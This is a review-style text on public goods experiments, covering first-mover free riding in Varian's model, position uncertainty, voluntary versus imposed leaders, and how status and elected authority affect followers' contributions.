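### How a first mover can leave the bill to someone else

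Each player has 17 tokens and earns 50 points for every token kept. A player who contributes *g* tokens, when the two together contribute *G*, earns

50(17 − *g*) + *t*(68*G* − *G*²).

The two players value the project differently, with *t* equal to 1.32 for one and 0.89 for the other. For the high-value player, the fifteenth token in the pot adds 51.5 points and the sixteenth adds 48.8. A token is worth 50 points if she keeps it, so she would supply 15 tokens alone. The low-value player would supply 6. Each gives one token fewer for every token the other gives, so if she has put in 4, he adds only 2. The pair would earn the most with 23 tokens in the pot, which is more than either would supply alone.

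If they choose simultaneously, in the only equilibrium she gives 15 and he gives nothing. She would like to leave the project to him, but if he gave 6, she would want to add another 9, and he would then prefer to give nothing. Moving first lets her commit to an amount before he chooses. The table shows what she earns from different first contributions if he then does what is best for himself.

| High-value player gives first | Low-value player adds | Total | High-value player earns |
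|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 1,340 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1,190 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 1,040 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1,115 |
| 15 | 0 | 15 | 1,150 |

The first mover's first six tokens add nothing to the total because the second mover gives one fewer for each of them. The first mover does best by giving nothing, and the project gets 6 tokens instead of 15. The second mover earns 890 points, compared with 1,555 if the first mover had supplied all 15.

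If the low-value player goes first, he gives nothing and she gives 15, as in the simultaneous game. A fundraiser with these two donors should therefore ask the low-value donor first. Going first instead of second is worth 665 points to him and only 190 to her, so he would outbid her for the first move.

The total falls only if the players' preferences are fairly similar. In a second version of the game, *t* is 0.78 for the low-value player, who would give only 2 tokens if the other player gave nothing. That is too little for the high-value player to rely on, so she gives 15 whichever player moves first.

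### Followers who refused to pay

Gächter and colleagues recruited 192 students in Nottingham and tested both versions with the players moving simultaneously, or with either one going first. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and were randomly re-paired each round. These are the results for the first version, with the predictions in brackets.

| Order | Total contributed | High-value player earned | Low-value player earned |
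|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 14.3 (15) | 1,289 (1,150) | 1,311 (1,555) |
| Low-value player first | 13.3 (15) | 1,293 (1,150) | 1,269 (1,555) |
| High-value player first | 10.2 (6) | 1,203 (1,340) | 1,228 (890) |

The total was lowest when the high-value player went first, as Varian's model predicts, but she earned less than in the simultaneous game. The average earnings and totals imply that she gave nearly 8 tokens when she went first, compared with 10.5 in the simultaneous game, and that the second mover added between 2 and 3. So she held back, but far less than a selfish player should.

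One reason for caution is that a second mover can punish a first mover at little loss to himself. If the first mover gives nothing and the second mover also gives nothing, the second mover loses 40 points and the first mover loses 490. Across the two sequential orders, 65 per cent of the cases in which a second mover gave less than was in his own interest came after a first contribution of 0 to 2 tokens. Such cases also became more common in the last five rounds.

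Gächter and colleagues conclude that second movers were willing to punish first movers who gave too little but unwilling to reward those who gave. This fits the results better when the low-value player went first. In that order, 49 per cent of second movers gave less than was best for themselves and 26 per cent gave more. When the high-value player went first, only 9 per cent gave less and 31 per cent gave more. But this extra giving did not cluster after any particular level of first contribution, so much of it may not have been a reward for generosity.

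The second version gives better evidence that first movers could not count on rewards. When the high-value player went first, she usually gave close to the predicted 15 tokens and the other player usually gave nothing. Both players earned most when they moved second; she earned 1,321 points then, compared with 1,164 when she went first. To share the burden as first mover, she would have had to give less and trust him to make up the difference. If she gave 10, adding the other 5 would lower his earnings by about 80 points. When he went first and gave nothing, she could punish him by giving 10 instead of 15, which lowered her earnings by about 35 points and his by about 170.

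### Nearly equal players

Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, had earlier tested the model on 126 students in Wisconsin. The two players valued the project almost equally. Alone, one would have supplied 9 units and the other 8. In theory, the 9-unit player supplies all 9 units in the simultaneous game. In the sequential game, she should move first and give nothing, leaving the other player to supply 8.

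Over 14 rounds, pairs contributed an average of 8.6 units when they moved simultaneously and 7.2 when they moved in turn. In the last five rounds, the averages were 7.2 and 6.6. Since the predicted difference was only one unit, these totals provide little evidence about the model. The split between players is more informative. In the simultaneous game, they gave almost equal amounts, though theory predicted 9 and 0. In the sequential game, the second player gave somewhat more than the first, but the difference was not significant.

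A third group of students played a best-shot game, in which they again gave in turn but only the larger of the two contributions counted. In the last five rounds, 61 per cent of these pairs reached the selfish outcome, where the first player gives nothing and the second gives 8, compared with 17 per cent in the ordinary sequential game. Andreoni and colleagues argue that people abandon the selfish outcome if another one is both more equal and better for the player who loses out under the selfish one. Sharing the cost meets both conditions in the ordinary game, but in the best-shot game it wastes money, because two contributions of 4 provide no more than one. A first mover is therefore more likely to get away with giving nothing when the project needs only one contributor.

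Varian's result also depends on the first mover knowing how much the second values the project. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) shows that without this knowledge, early players may be wary of relying on later ones, and expected contributions may be higher when players move in turn than when they move simultaneously. In the first Nottingham game, a high-value player who gives nothing earns 1,340 if the other player supplies 6 tokens and 850 if he supplies none, whether because he is punishing her or because he has no use for the project. She is guaranteed 1,150 if she supplies all 15 tokens herself, so she should free ride only if she is at least 61 per cent sure that he will supply the 6 tokens.

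### Contributing without knowing who comes next

A second theory predicts that selfish players may contribute *more* when they move in turn. Gallice and Monzón (2019), in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty*, use the ordinary public goods game. Players are placed in a random order, and each can contribute one token or keep it. They see what the few players immediately ahead of them did, but are not told their own place in the order.

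Suppose there are ten players, the MPCR is 0.25, and everyone contributes unless they see that someone ahead has not. If all ten contribute, each receives 2.5 for the token given up, a gain of 1.5. If a player keeps her token after everyone ahead of her has contributed, everyone behind her keeps theirs too, and she receives 0.25 for each player ahead of her.

A player who knows she is third earns 0.5 by keeping her token, so she contributes it, but a player who knows she is ninth earns 2 by keeping hers, so she keeps it. When players know their places, contributions therefore break down, starting with the last player and working backward.

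Now suppose she sees one contribution ahead of her and does not know her place. She could be anywhere from second to tenth, with five players ahead of her on average. Keeping her token is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, less than the 1.5 she gains by contributing. Every player who sees a contribution makes the same calculation, including the last.

Seeing more of the line weakens this incentive, because a player who sees four people ahead of her knows that she is at least fifth. If players see the last *s* decisions in a group of *n*, Gallice and Monzón's condition for full contribution can be written as

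MPCR ≥ 2 / (*n* − *s* + 1).

In the example, an MPCR of 0.25 is enough for full contribution to be possible if players see up to three decisions, but not if they see four. Selfish players contribute nothing below the threshold, and full contribution is possible but not certain above it, because a player has no reason to give if she expects everyone after her to keep their tokens whatever she does.

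The equilibrium also depends on how players respond to a missing contribution. If they see two or more earlier decisions, one player cannot get the others contributing again, because the next player will still see that someone kept a token. If they see only one, a single contribution can be enough. In that case, when the MPCR is high enough, the equilibrium requires players to sometimes contribute even after seeing that the previous player did not.

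Anwar, Bruno and SenGupta (2022), in *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty*, extend the theory to groups that move one after another, such as donors who give to a crowdfunding campaign between updates of its running total. They find that full contribution is still possible.

### Does hiding the order help?

*Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* reports an experiment with 96 participants at Lancaster University, who played in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.75. They stated what they would do after each possible set of earlier decisions. They contributed in 68 per cent of these situations when they saw up to two decisions and did not know their position. The share was 72 per cent when they saw only one decision, but 58 per cent when they saw two and knew their position. Hiding the order therefore seemed to increase contributions, as the theory predicts.

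The participants' individual choices fitted the theory less well. Only an estimated 18 to 26 per cent behaved as it prescribes when the order was hidden, and most of the others were conditional cooperators or gave regardless of what they saw. After seeing that the one visible player had not contributed, participants gave 54 per cent of the time, close to the theory's 53 per cent. But an estimated 41 per cent of participants in that condition always gave, so the match may reflect a mix of different kinds of people rather than individuals who each gave about half the time.

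This experiment had no simultaneous game, so it could not show whether moving in turn raised contributions. Riyanto, Roy and Wong (2025) included one in *Does position uncertainty foster cooperation?*, in which 288 students in Singapore played 40 rounds in groups of eight. With an MPCR of 0.625, about five of the eight players contributed when they could see earlier decisions, significantly more than in the simultaneous game. It made no difference whether players saw up to two or five earlier decisions without knowing their position, or saw all of them and knew their position.

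A lower MPCR of 0.375 provided a sharper test. In a group of eight, the theory allows full contribution at this MPCR if players see two decisions, but predicts none if they see five. In both cases, roughly three of the eight players contributed. Among players who had seen only contributions, about 60 per cent contributed, compared with about 80 per cent at the higher MPCR. The number of decisions they saw again did not matter.

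Riyanto and colleagues conclude that seeing earlier decisions raises contributions and that hiding the order adds nothing. They suggest that their larger groups may explain why contributions did not collapse near the end of the line when players knew their place. The comparison also differed in that players in Lancaster saw at most two decisions whether or not they knew their place, while in Singapore those who knew their place also saw more decisions. In Singapore, however, hiding the order did appear to reduce the decline in contributions over the rounds.

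Some players seem to have given to influence others. In Singapore, the first player contributed most often, and later players contributed less even after seeing the same number of contributions. But when players knew the order, the last one still gave at least 40 per cent of the time, even though nobody was left to influence. Conditional cooperation explains this more easily than self-interest does.

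### Will others copy or do less?

Whether others copy a first mover depends partly on how the first contribution changes the value of theirs. If a town needs one lifeboat and a donor buys it, others have no reason to buy a second. But if each contribution is worth the same however many came before it, others may follow out of reciprocity or in the hope of influencing later players.

Hoel's 1991 analysis of unilateral emission cuts addresses the argument that a country should cut emissions first to set a good example. If the damage from each extra tonne rises with total emissions, one country's cut reduces the harm each extra tonne does to the others. Countries that care only about their own costs and benefits then emit more, which cancels part of the cut.

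For example, suppose two countries each gain 12 − *A* from one more unit of cuts, where *A* is the total they have already made, and the cost of a country's next unit equals the number of units it has cut so far. Acting selfishly, each cuts 4 units, for a total of 8. If one country decides to cut 6, the other cuts only 3, and the total rises only to 9, so half of the extra effort is lost. In the Nottingham game all of it would be lost, because every token costs the same to give, whereas here the second country saves less with each further cut it abandons.

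This effect could not arise in Moxnes and van der Heijden's pollution game, because every token in the harmful project did the same damage, so a leader's restraint never made it less harmful for others to invest. The experiment shows that a leader's example can work when this effect is absent, but not that others will copy unilateral emission cuts.

Hoel also considered what happens when countries later negotiate a treaty. A country that has already committed to cutting emissions has less to offer in return for cuts by others, and total emissions under the agreement may be higher than if that country had acted selfishly. A first mover in this position may do better to make part of its effort conditional on what others do.

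Past behaviour can help show which response is more likely. If others did more whenever the first mover cut back, they were probably adjusting to the total, and further effort by the first mover will partly replace theirs. If they cut back too, they may have been following the example, unless something else, such as a recession, led everyone to do less.

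## Volunteers and appointed leaders

Experimenters randomly chose most of the leaders described so far. Outside the laboratory, many first movers volunteer, and followers may be more impressed by a sacrifice that nobody required.

If groups give more when their leader is a volunteer, it may be because volunteers are more generous than the average member and so set a higher example. Followers may also respond more to the same contribution when they know that the leader volunteered to make it. If generosity fully explains the difference, a group could do as well by appointing a generous person, but it would need a volunteer to get the second effect.

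### The same order of leaders, chosen and imposed

Rivas and Sutter compared volunteer and appointed leaders in fixed groups of four, again with 25 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In 17 groups, any member could become the leader by entering a contribution in the first 60 seconds of a round. The other three saw this contribution and then made their own simultaneously. If nobody volunteered in time, all four contributed without seeing one another's choices.

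Another 14 groups had imposed leaders, in an order copied from the voluntary groups. If member 3 had volunteered in round one and member 1 in round two, members 3 and 1 of the matched group had to go first in those rounds. This kept the number and order of leaders the same, but not the kind of person who led, since member 3 of the matched group might well have been a free rider.

The table shows averages over 16 rounds. Rivas and Sutter report the group averages. The approximate split between leaders and followers is derived from their regression, and the earnings are calculated from the payoff formula.

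| | Leader gives | Each other member gives | Group average | Leader earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary leader | 18.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 (63%) | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| Imposed leader | 11.8 | 7.7 | 8.7 (35%) | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| No leader | – | 10.0 | 10.0 (40%) | – | 31.0 |

Groups with voluntary leaders contributed significantly more than groups with imposed leaders or no leader, and imposing a leader made no significant difference. The published article, *The benefits of voluntary leadership in experimental public goods games* (Rivas and Sutter, 2011), draws the same conclusion. Volunteers earned about one token more than people in groups without a leader, while imposed leaders earned almost 4 tokens less than people in those groups.

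The 40 per cent for groups without a leader is Güth and colleagues' result, which Rivas and Sutter reused. The 35 per cent for groups with imposed leaders is harder to reconcile with that earlier experiment. Güth and colleagues' leaders without power also had no choice about leading, and their groups gave 52 per cent with the same endowment and MPCR. Compared with that figure, volunteering adds 11 percentage points instead of 28. With so few groups, chance could explain much of the gap between 35 and 52 per cent. The order of leaders may also have mattered. Güth and colleagues' leaders either kept the role or took it in rotation, while Rivas and Sutter's imposed leaders changed in an order that came from another group and had no meaning in their own.

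### A member who goes last

In 18 other groups, Rivas and Sutter picked one member by lot to contribute after seeing what the other three had given. These groups averaged 10.9 tokens, or 44 per cent, not significantly more than groups without a leader. Moving in sequence therefore does not raise contributions by itself.

The payoffs may explain why. A leader who contributes first can influence three people, and if all of them match her, each token she gives returns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 tokens to her. When three people contribute before a single last mover, each of them can influence only the last mover. Even if he matches their average, an extra token from one of them raises his contribution by only a third of a token, and returns 0.4 × 1.33, or about 0.53 tokens, to the person who gave it. Rivas and Sutter suggest another reason, that members may see someone who waits for their contributions as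 checking up on them.

Members did not much want a last mover either. Groups voted on the arrangement for the final rounds, and all four members had to agree. Only 2 of the 18 groups with a last mover kept one in the first vote, and 3 did in the second. Of the 17 groups whose members had been free to volunteer, 7 voted to keep that freedom in the first vote and 10 in the second.

### Who steps forward, and why

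Bruttel, Eisenkopf and Nithammer (2024), in *Pre-election communication in public good games with endogenous leaders*, conclude from earlier experiments that most participants consider leading by example undesirable and that prosocial people are more inclined to do it. Haigner and Wakolbinger (2010), in *To lead or not to lead*, found that groups with voluntary leaders did better than groups with imposed ones. But they asked only one randomly selected member of each group to lead, and just 5 of the 18 agreed, so their evidence on volunteers comes from very few groups.

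Those figures come from *Who are the voluntary leaders?* (Préget, Nguyen-Van and Willinger, 2012), which examined which types of player volunteer. Forty people in Montpellier filled in tables like those used in Zurich, stating what they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. They then played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, with an MPCR of 0.5 and 60 seconds in which anyone could go first.

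Someone volunteered to lead in 95.5 per cent of the rounds, on average within 10 seconds. Conditional cooperators led in 32 per cent of rounds and free riders in 16 per cent, and no free rider led in the first round. Préget and colleagues had thought conditional cooperators might hold back, since people who want to match others' contributions have good reason to see them first, but had also expected them to be optimistic that others would reciprocate.

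After controlling for other characteristics, free riders who led gave no less as leaders than conditional cooperators did, but they gave significantly less as followers. Some of them presumably gave to encourage the others to contribute. A volunteer's generous contribution as leader is therefore weak evidence of how that person will behave when someone else leads.

In *Voluntary leadership*, Arbak and Villeval (2013) looked more closely at why people volunteer to lead. Their 141 students in Lyon played 30 rounds in groups of three, changing groups after each round. Each student had 20 points, and the MPCR was 0.5. In the voluntary rounds, each member said whether they were willing to go first and, if so, how much they would give. If more than one volunteered, the computer picked one at random. The other volunteers became followers, who saw the leader's contribution and could change the amount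 they had offered.

About a quarter of participants volunteered to lead in a typical round. In the standard voluntary condition, leaders earned 19.5 points on average, less than the 20 they would have had if everyone had kept everything, while their followers earned 25.8. Arbak and Villeval nevertheless think some volunteers hoped to profit, because people were more likely to lead again if followers had responded well the last time. When players could see who had given little to charity before the game, they were less willing to lead a group with two such people in it.

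Other volunteers seem to have wanted to help. Frequent volunteers had given nearly twice as much of their show-up fee to charity as people who seldom volunteered. Women who volunteered but were not drawn as leaders raised their contributions by 15 per cent on average as followers, while men in the same position cut theirs by 27 per cent. Arbak and Villeval take this as a sign that some men volunteered for the sake of their image.

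That last inference is shaky, because a man who gives only to get others to follow will also give less once he can no longer influence anyone. Arbak and Villeval favour image as the explanation because these men kept volunteering even though it lost them money, but they may have kept hoping for more generous followers.

### Do followers respond more to a volunteer?

The copied order in Rivas and Sutter's experiment cannot show whether followers gave more because the leader had volunteered or because the leader gave more. Volunteers gave about 6 tokens more than imposed leaders, and their followers gave about 7 tokens more. The Erfurt estimates, which probably overstate the effect of a lasting example, imply that 6 extra tokens from a leader in every round would raise each follower's contribution by about 5 tokens on average over 16 rounds. Followers might have given the remaining 2 tokens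 or so because the leader had volunteered, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Since the groups stayed together, generous followers may also have encouraged members to volunteer and give more. Préget and colleagues likewise say that the two explanations cannot be separated without knowing what type of person the leaders were.

Arbak and Villeval's experiment comes closer, because it also had ten rounds with imposed leaders and recorded how often each follower had been willing to lead at other times. Followers contributed slightly less when the leader was a volunteer than when an imposed leader had contributed the same amount, whereas they should have contributed more if people value a voluntary sacrifice. In the middle ten rounds, the two followers together gave 104 per cent of what an imposed leader gave and 78 per cent of what a volunteer gave.

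The likely reason is that volunteering removes the most generous people from among the followers. Volunteers who lost the draw to lead gave an average of 10.2 points as followers, compared with 2.9 for people who had chosen to follow. An imposed leader has some of these willing people among her followers. A volunteer usually doesn't, because she may be the only one in her group who wanted to lead.

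Arbak and Villeval estimate that followers contributed slightly more when the leader was imposed than when the leader had volunteered, even after controlling for how often each follower volunteered. The difference was only weakly significant, and the control is incomplete because participants did not state whether they would have liked to lead in the rounds with imposed leaders. Still, the estimate does not support the idea that followers reward leaders for choosing the role.

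An experiment in Munich with 236 participants had a similar result. In each group of four, two members received 0.4 from every token in the pot and two received 0.8. The experimenters either appointed a leader at random or let members volunteer, and they measured how prosocial each person was with a separate set of choices about dividing money. Volunteers with the lower return gave more than appointed leaders with the lower return, even after adjusting for how prosocial they were. Followers contributed about the same in both cases. Those with the lower return gave 25 per cent less than a leader with the same return who had been appointed, and 52 per cent less than one who had volunteered.

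The volunteers' larger contributions mostly widened the gap between what they gave and what others gave. Unequal returns may have made this worse, since members could disagree about who ought to give most, and a follower with the higher return could point to the leader's smaller stake as the standard. The result may not hold in groups whose members all gain equally.

Potters and colleagues reduced the problem of self-selection in their 2005 experiment by assigning roles at random and letting pairs vote only on whether the follower would see the leader's choice. In this game, a contribution returned 0, 30 or 60 pence, and only the leader knew which. Both players had to agree, and they learned how each had voted. Followers copied 85 per cent of contributions when the pair had chosen to move in turn and 81 per cent when the experimenters had imposed that order, not a significant difference.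 The figures for the imposed order match those of the 2007 experiment, so the two papers evidently report the same sessions for that condition.

These followers had a selfish reason to copy the leader, because they could infer something about the return from the leader's choice, so they may have had little use for a sign of goodwill. A better test, which none of these experiments included, would use a game where everyone knows the return. The experimenters would ask all members whether they wanted to lead, appoint some of the willing ones at random, and tell only some followers that their leader had been willing.

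### When nobody wants to go first

Comparisons of volunteers with imposed leaders leave out the rounds in which nobody volunteers, when contributions are low. In Montpellier, members gave an average of 1.4 tokens in rounds without a leader, while leaders gave 12.8 and followers 7.2 in the other rounds. At those averages, a leader earned 24.4 tokens, a follower 30.0 and a member of a group without a leader 21.4. Each member therefore did best if someone else led, but leading still seemed better than having no leader. The true gain from leading was probably smaller, because most rounds without a leader came late in the game, when people tend to give less anyway.

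In Lyon, 43 per cent of groups in the voluntary rounds had no leader. Members earned 20.8 points on average in those groups and 23.7 in groups with a volunteer, or about 22.4 across all the voluntary rounds. With imposed leaders they earned 23.1. Groups with a volunteer did slightly better than groups with an imposed leader, as Arbak and Villeval say, but on these averages, always appointing a leader would have done better than waiting for volunteers. The comparison is rough because the rounds with imposed leaders all came in the middle of the sessions.

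Much the same happened in Munich. Members volunteered in about three-quarters of the rounds. Contributions were higher than in the simultaneous game when someone volunteered and lower when nobody did. Over all rounds, members who could volunteer gave an average of 8.4 tokens out of 20, compared with 7.2 in the simultaneous game and 8.2 or 9.2 with appointed leaders, depending on the leader's return. None of the differences from the simultaneous game was significant.

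Rivas and Sutter's groups mostly avoided the problem because someone volunteered in about 97 per cent of rounds. Arbak and Villeval attribute the difference between the two experiments to the number of leaders, saying that several members could lead at once in Rivas and Sutter's groups. But Rivas and Sutter report that only the first person to contribute led, and the other three then moved together. Keeping the groups together seems a more likely explanation. Rivas and Sutter's volunteers, in Jena, could hope to gain from a cooperative group in later rounds, while Arbak and Villeval's, in Lyon, faced new partners every time. Fixed groups in Montpellier also found a leader almost always, although those in Munich did so less often.

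A leader's refusal to lead may also reduce contributions more than a rule against leading would. In Potters and colleagues' experiment, 81 per cent of pairs agreed to let the follower see the leader's choice. The rest failed to agree, usually because the leader voted against it. These pairs contributed less than pairs in which the experimenters had hidden the leader's choice. When the return was 60 pence, so that even a selfish leader would gain by contributing, 98 per cent of leaders contributed if the experimenters hid their choice, but only 69 per cent did after a failed vote. Followers also contributed less often after a failed vote, 22 per cent of the time compared with 34 per cent.

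Part of this is selection, since the leaders who voted to hide their choices had earlier been slightly less successful at getting followers to copy them. The vote itself may also have undermined cooperation, because one of the two players learned that the other had rejected an arrangement that would have helped them both. Haigner and Wakolbinger, by contrast, found that a member's decision to contribute last did not undermine cooperation.

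Pairs that agreed to move in turn made an average of 1.15 contributions a round, out of a possible 2, compared with 1.09 for pairs that had to move in turn. But pairs that failed to agree made only 0.46, which brought the average for all pairs that voted down to about 1.02. Potters and colleagues conclude that a fundraiser would do best to have the informed donor give first and to announce the gift, rather than let the donors decide whether to do this.

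Reluctance to go first can also protect a group. In Varian's model, a player who values the project highly can move first, give little and leave the other player to fund it. Nosenzo and Sefton (2012) let players in this kind of game choose when to commit to a contribution, and found that they tended to delay and avoided having the high-value player go first. That order seldom occurred, but when it did, contributions were lower, as the model predicts, according to an earlier version of the paper by Nosenzo and colleagues (2009). The players may have judged their partners well, since high-value players in Nottingham earned less when they had to go first than when both players contributed simultaneously.

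## Which people and positions make effective leaders

A large first contribution is an unreliable guide to whom a group should appoint as leader, because selfish people also give to encourage others. In *Who Makes a Good Leader?*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2012) therefore classified people by how they behaved as followers, when they had nobody left to influence.

### Cooperative leaders

Participants made decisions as both leaders and followers. As followers, they stated how much they would give in response to each contribution the leader might make. These responses showed how cooperative each person was, which could then be compared with what that person contributed as leader. Groups did best when led by people who had been cooperative as followers.

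Cooperative people might give more as leaders because they care more about the group, or because they expect more from their followers. The two are easy to confuse. In the usual game with four players and an MPCR of 0.4, a leader breaks even if each follower adds half a token for each token she contributes. A selfish leader who expects 0.6 tokens from each follower contributes because she gains 0.12 per token. If she expects only 0.3, she would lose 0.24, so she keeps the token. But the other three players would together gain 1.38 in that case, so a leader who values their earnings even a fifth as much as her own contributes with either expectation.

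Gächter and colleagues therefore accounted for what leaders expected from followers. Cooperative leaders expected more, apparently because people tend to assume others are like themselves (the false consensus effect). They also gave more than uncooperative leaders with the same expectations, and Gächter and colleagues attribute much of the difference between types to social motives. Persuading a free rider that followers will respond would thus remove only part of the gap.

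In a repeated game, an optimistic leader who expects others to be as cooperative as she is will often be disappointed. Leaders in Erfurt cut their contributions when followers gave less than they did.

Free riders in Montpellier led as generously as conditional cooperators, but they had volunteered to lead and were in fixed groups, where a selfish leader has more rounds to recover what she gives. A free rider that a group appoints may well give less.

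### Status awarded in the laboratory

Fundraisers like to ask prominent donors first. These donors are often rich and well informed, so others might follow them for reasons other than prestige. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, ruled out those reasons by giving people a status unrelated to money or knowledge.

The experimenters recruited 96 people in Pittsburgh for eight sessions of 12. Everyone first took a quiz whose last question asked how many millions of dollars in research money the University of Pittsburgh had received from the National Institutes of Health. The six people with the largest answers formed the high-status group in half of the sessions, and the six with the smallest answers formed it in the other half. The experimenters told the high-status group only that they had scored well. They called these six to the front one at a time,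 gave each a ribbon and a shiny folder with a gold star, asked for applause and seated them in the front rows. The others received plain yellow folders and sat at the back.

Each high-status player then played 12 rounds with anonymous low-status partners, usually a different one each time. A player could keep a dollar or contribute it, and each contribution paid both players 75 cents. These are the same incentives as in Nottingham when a contribution returned 30 pence and both players knew it. The high-status player went first in four sessions and second in the other four.

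| | High-status player first | Low-status player first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders contributing | 55% | 33% |
| Followers contributing if the leader did | 45% | 30% |
| Followers contributing if the leader did not | 6% | 5% |
| Contributions per pair, out of 2 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Leader's earnings over 12 rounds | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Follower's earnings over 12 rounds | $16.10 | $14.60 |

Total contributions were 80 per cent higher when the high-status player went first, and all four of those sessions had higher totals than any of the other four. The difference in how often followers copied a contribution was less certain (one-sided *p* = 0.08).

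Most of the increase came from high-status leaders contributing more often. If followers had responded to them as they did to low-status leaders, each pair would still have made about 0.74 contributions a round, three-quarters of the way from the low-status average of 0.46 to the high-status average of 0.83. High-status leaders contributed more often from the start, 64 per cent of the time in the first six rounds compared with 44 per cent for low-status leaders.

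As in Nottingham, contributing pays only if it raises the follower's chance of contributing by more than about 33 percentage points. A high-status leader's contribution raised that chance by 39 points, and a low-status leader's raised it by 25. On average, high-status leaders gained only about 4 cents from each contribution, and low-status leaders lost about 6 cents.

### Why a gold star could matter

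Kumru and Vesterlund suggest that people like to associate themselves with those of higher status and can do so by giving to the same cause. In their model, a low-status follower loses 25 cents by copying a contribution, so he copies it if the association is worth more than that to him. The leader dislikes being associated with someone of lower status, but she gains 50 cents when both contribute instead of neither, so she contributes if she expects him to copy her and would pay less than 50 cents to avoid the association. If the low-status player goes first, the high-status player has no reason to copy him, so neither contributes.

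Followers might instead have thought that the people with stars were cleverer and understood the game better. Kumru and Vesterlund doubt this because the game was very simple and had nothing to do with the quiz. They also argue that if followers had trusted high-status leaders' judgement, they would also have copied those leaders' refusals more often, but they did not. This second argument is weaker because followers of low-status leaders already copied 95 per cent of refusals, leaving almost no room for an increase.

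Another possibility is that high status makes people more generous. Zheng, Schram and Song found that high-status players were less selfish than low-status ones in a game where one player proposes how much effort each should make and the other decides. Generosity could help explain why high-status leaders gave more, but not why high-status followers in Pittsburgh copied contributions less often than low-status followers did.

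High status seems to have helped leaders, and low status seems to have done them little harm. Low-status leaders in Pittsburgh contributed about as often as leaders in Nottingham, who had no assigned status, and followers copied them about as often. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments took place in different countries and used different currencies.

How people get their status may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Ball and colleagues found that status had less effect when players seemed to have earned it, through a quiz on obscure economic questions, than when it was obviously random. Kumru and Vesterlund, who adapted Ball and colleagues' award ceremony, think this was because the quiz struck people as unfair. In another experiment, high-status players contributed more than low-status ones when status supposedly reflected a real difference between people, but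 not when it was random.

A person with high status has little financial reason to volunteer to lead. In Pittsburgh, high-status players earned $12.80 as leaders and $14.60 as followers. Their partners earned more when the high-status player led, $16.10 compared with $12.20. A fundraiser may therefore have to ask a prominent donor to give first, although a donor with many followers would have more to gain from leading than one with a single partner.

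### A player whom everyone can see

A leader's influence can also come from her position in a group. Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, put four players in a network with one at the centre. The central player and the other three could see each other, which gave her a leading role even though she had no special powers. The experimenters gave this position to the highest scorer on a trivia quiz in some groups and to the lowest scorer in others. The network was the same in both cases, so comparing them shows how much status adds to the effect of being visible.

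Eckel and colleagues found that players paid more attention to a high-status central player and copied her more systematically, but tended to ignore a low-status one. High-status leaders roughly kept up their initial contributions but did not set an especially good example. Their groups were more stable because the other players copied them. The experiment had 80 participants in Valencia, enough for only 20 groups.

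From round 21, players could also punish. Punishment had less effect in groups whose central player had high status than in the other groups. One explanation is that followers in the high-status groups were already copying the leader, so there was less for punishment to correct.

In both the Pittsburgh and Valencia experiments, people copied a high-status player more readily, even though the games differed. The 80 per cent increase comes only from Pittsburgh. More copying does not guarantee more giving, because a high-status leader who gives little can lower contributions more than a low-status leader who does the same.

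A central position can even make a person less generous. In another network experiment, the central players held their groups together. In the conditions where players could vote to exclude one another, the central players gave significantly less than the others, who tolerated it, presumably because they were reluctant to expel the member they depended on most.

### Elected authorities in Bolivia

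Status given to people in a laboratory lasts about an hour. Jack and Recalde (2015), in *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, instead studied people who already held authority, the elected presidents of 52 rural communities in Bolivia. The job is unpaid, and according to local accounts few people seek it.

At a community meeting, 9 to 12 residents split into two groups. Each person earned 35 bolivianos for answering a questionnaire and 10 for attending, together about a day's farm wage. They could then give any of the money to buy environmental education books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. In some groups, everyone gave privately. In others, the president or a randomly chosen resident first announced a gift in front of the group, and the rest then gave behind a cardboard partition, so no one would find out if a follower gave nothing.

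The two groups at each meeting had different arrangements, so Jack and Recalde could compare people within the same community and avoid crediting a president's leadership for a community's existing cooperativeness. The table shows the average gifts of the 580 participants, in bolivianos.

| | Leader gave | Each follower gave | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | – | – | 7.8 |
| Randomly chosen leader | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
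| Elected president | 14.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |

Jack and Recalde estimate that a president who went first raised a group's total by 9.4 bolivianos, or about 20 per cent, after adjusting for differences between communities and participants. That is almost the price of one book, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 5.2). A randomly chosen leader had no clear effect on the total.

Presidents seem to have given more because they were leading. When they gave privately, they gave about as much as other residents, but only eight presidents did so. They may have wanted to influence their neighbours or to protect their own reputations, and the experiment cannot separate these motives. Randomly chosen leaders also gave in public, so publicity alone is unlikely to explain all of the presidents' increase.

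On the unadjusted averages, nearly all of the extra money came from the presidents themselves. Their followers gave 7.8 bolivianos each, the same as people in groups without a leader. But followers did respond to the size of the president's gift. Without a leader, 38 per cent of people gave at least 10 bolivianos. That share was an estimated 15 percentage points higher when the president had given at least 10, and 18 points lower when the president had given less. A small gift from someone in authority may therefore lead others to give less than they would without a leader.

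Followers responded to randomly chosen leaders in the same direction as to presidents, but less strongly. This difference was not significant, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that presidents gave more as leaders than that followers responded more to them. The presidents also chose how much to give, and a president who saw generous neighbours in the room might have given more for that reason. Of the 13 group and participant characteristics that Jack and Recalde checked, only household assets predicted how much leaders gave.

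Signalling explains part of the presidents' influence, but even followers who had inspected the books adjusted their gifts towards the president's. Personal characteristics seem to matter too. Jack and Recalde scored how closely each leader resembled a typical president in gender, education, wealth, attendance at meetings, trust in non-governmental organisations and being a teacher. Among randomly chosen leaders, those with higher scores had followers whose gifts were closer to their own, and those who most resembled a president did as well on this measure as actual presidents. This comparison involves only 36 randomly chosen leaders and 34 presidents, and it cannot show which characteristic was responsible.

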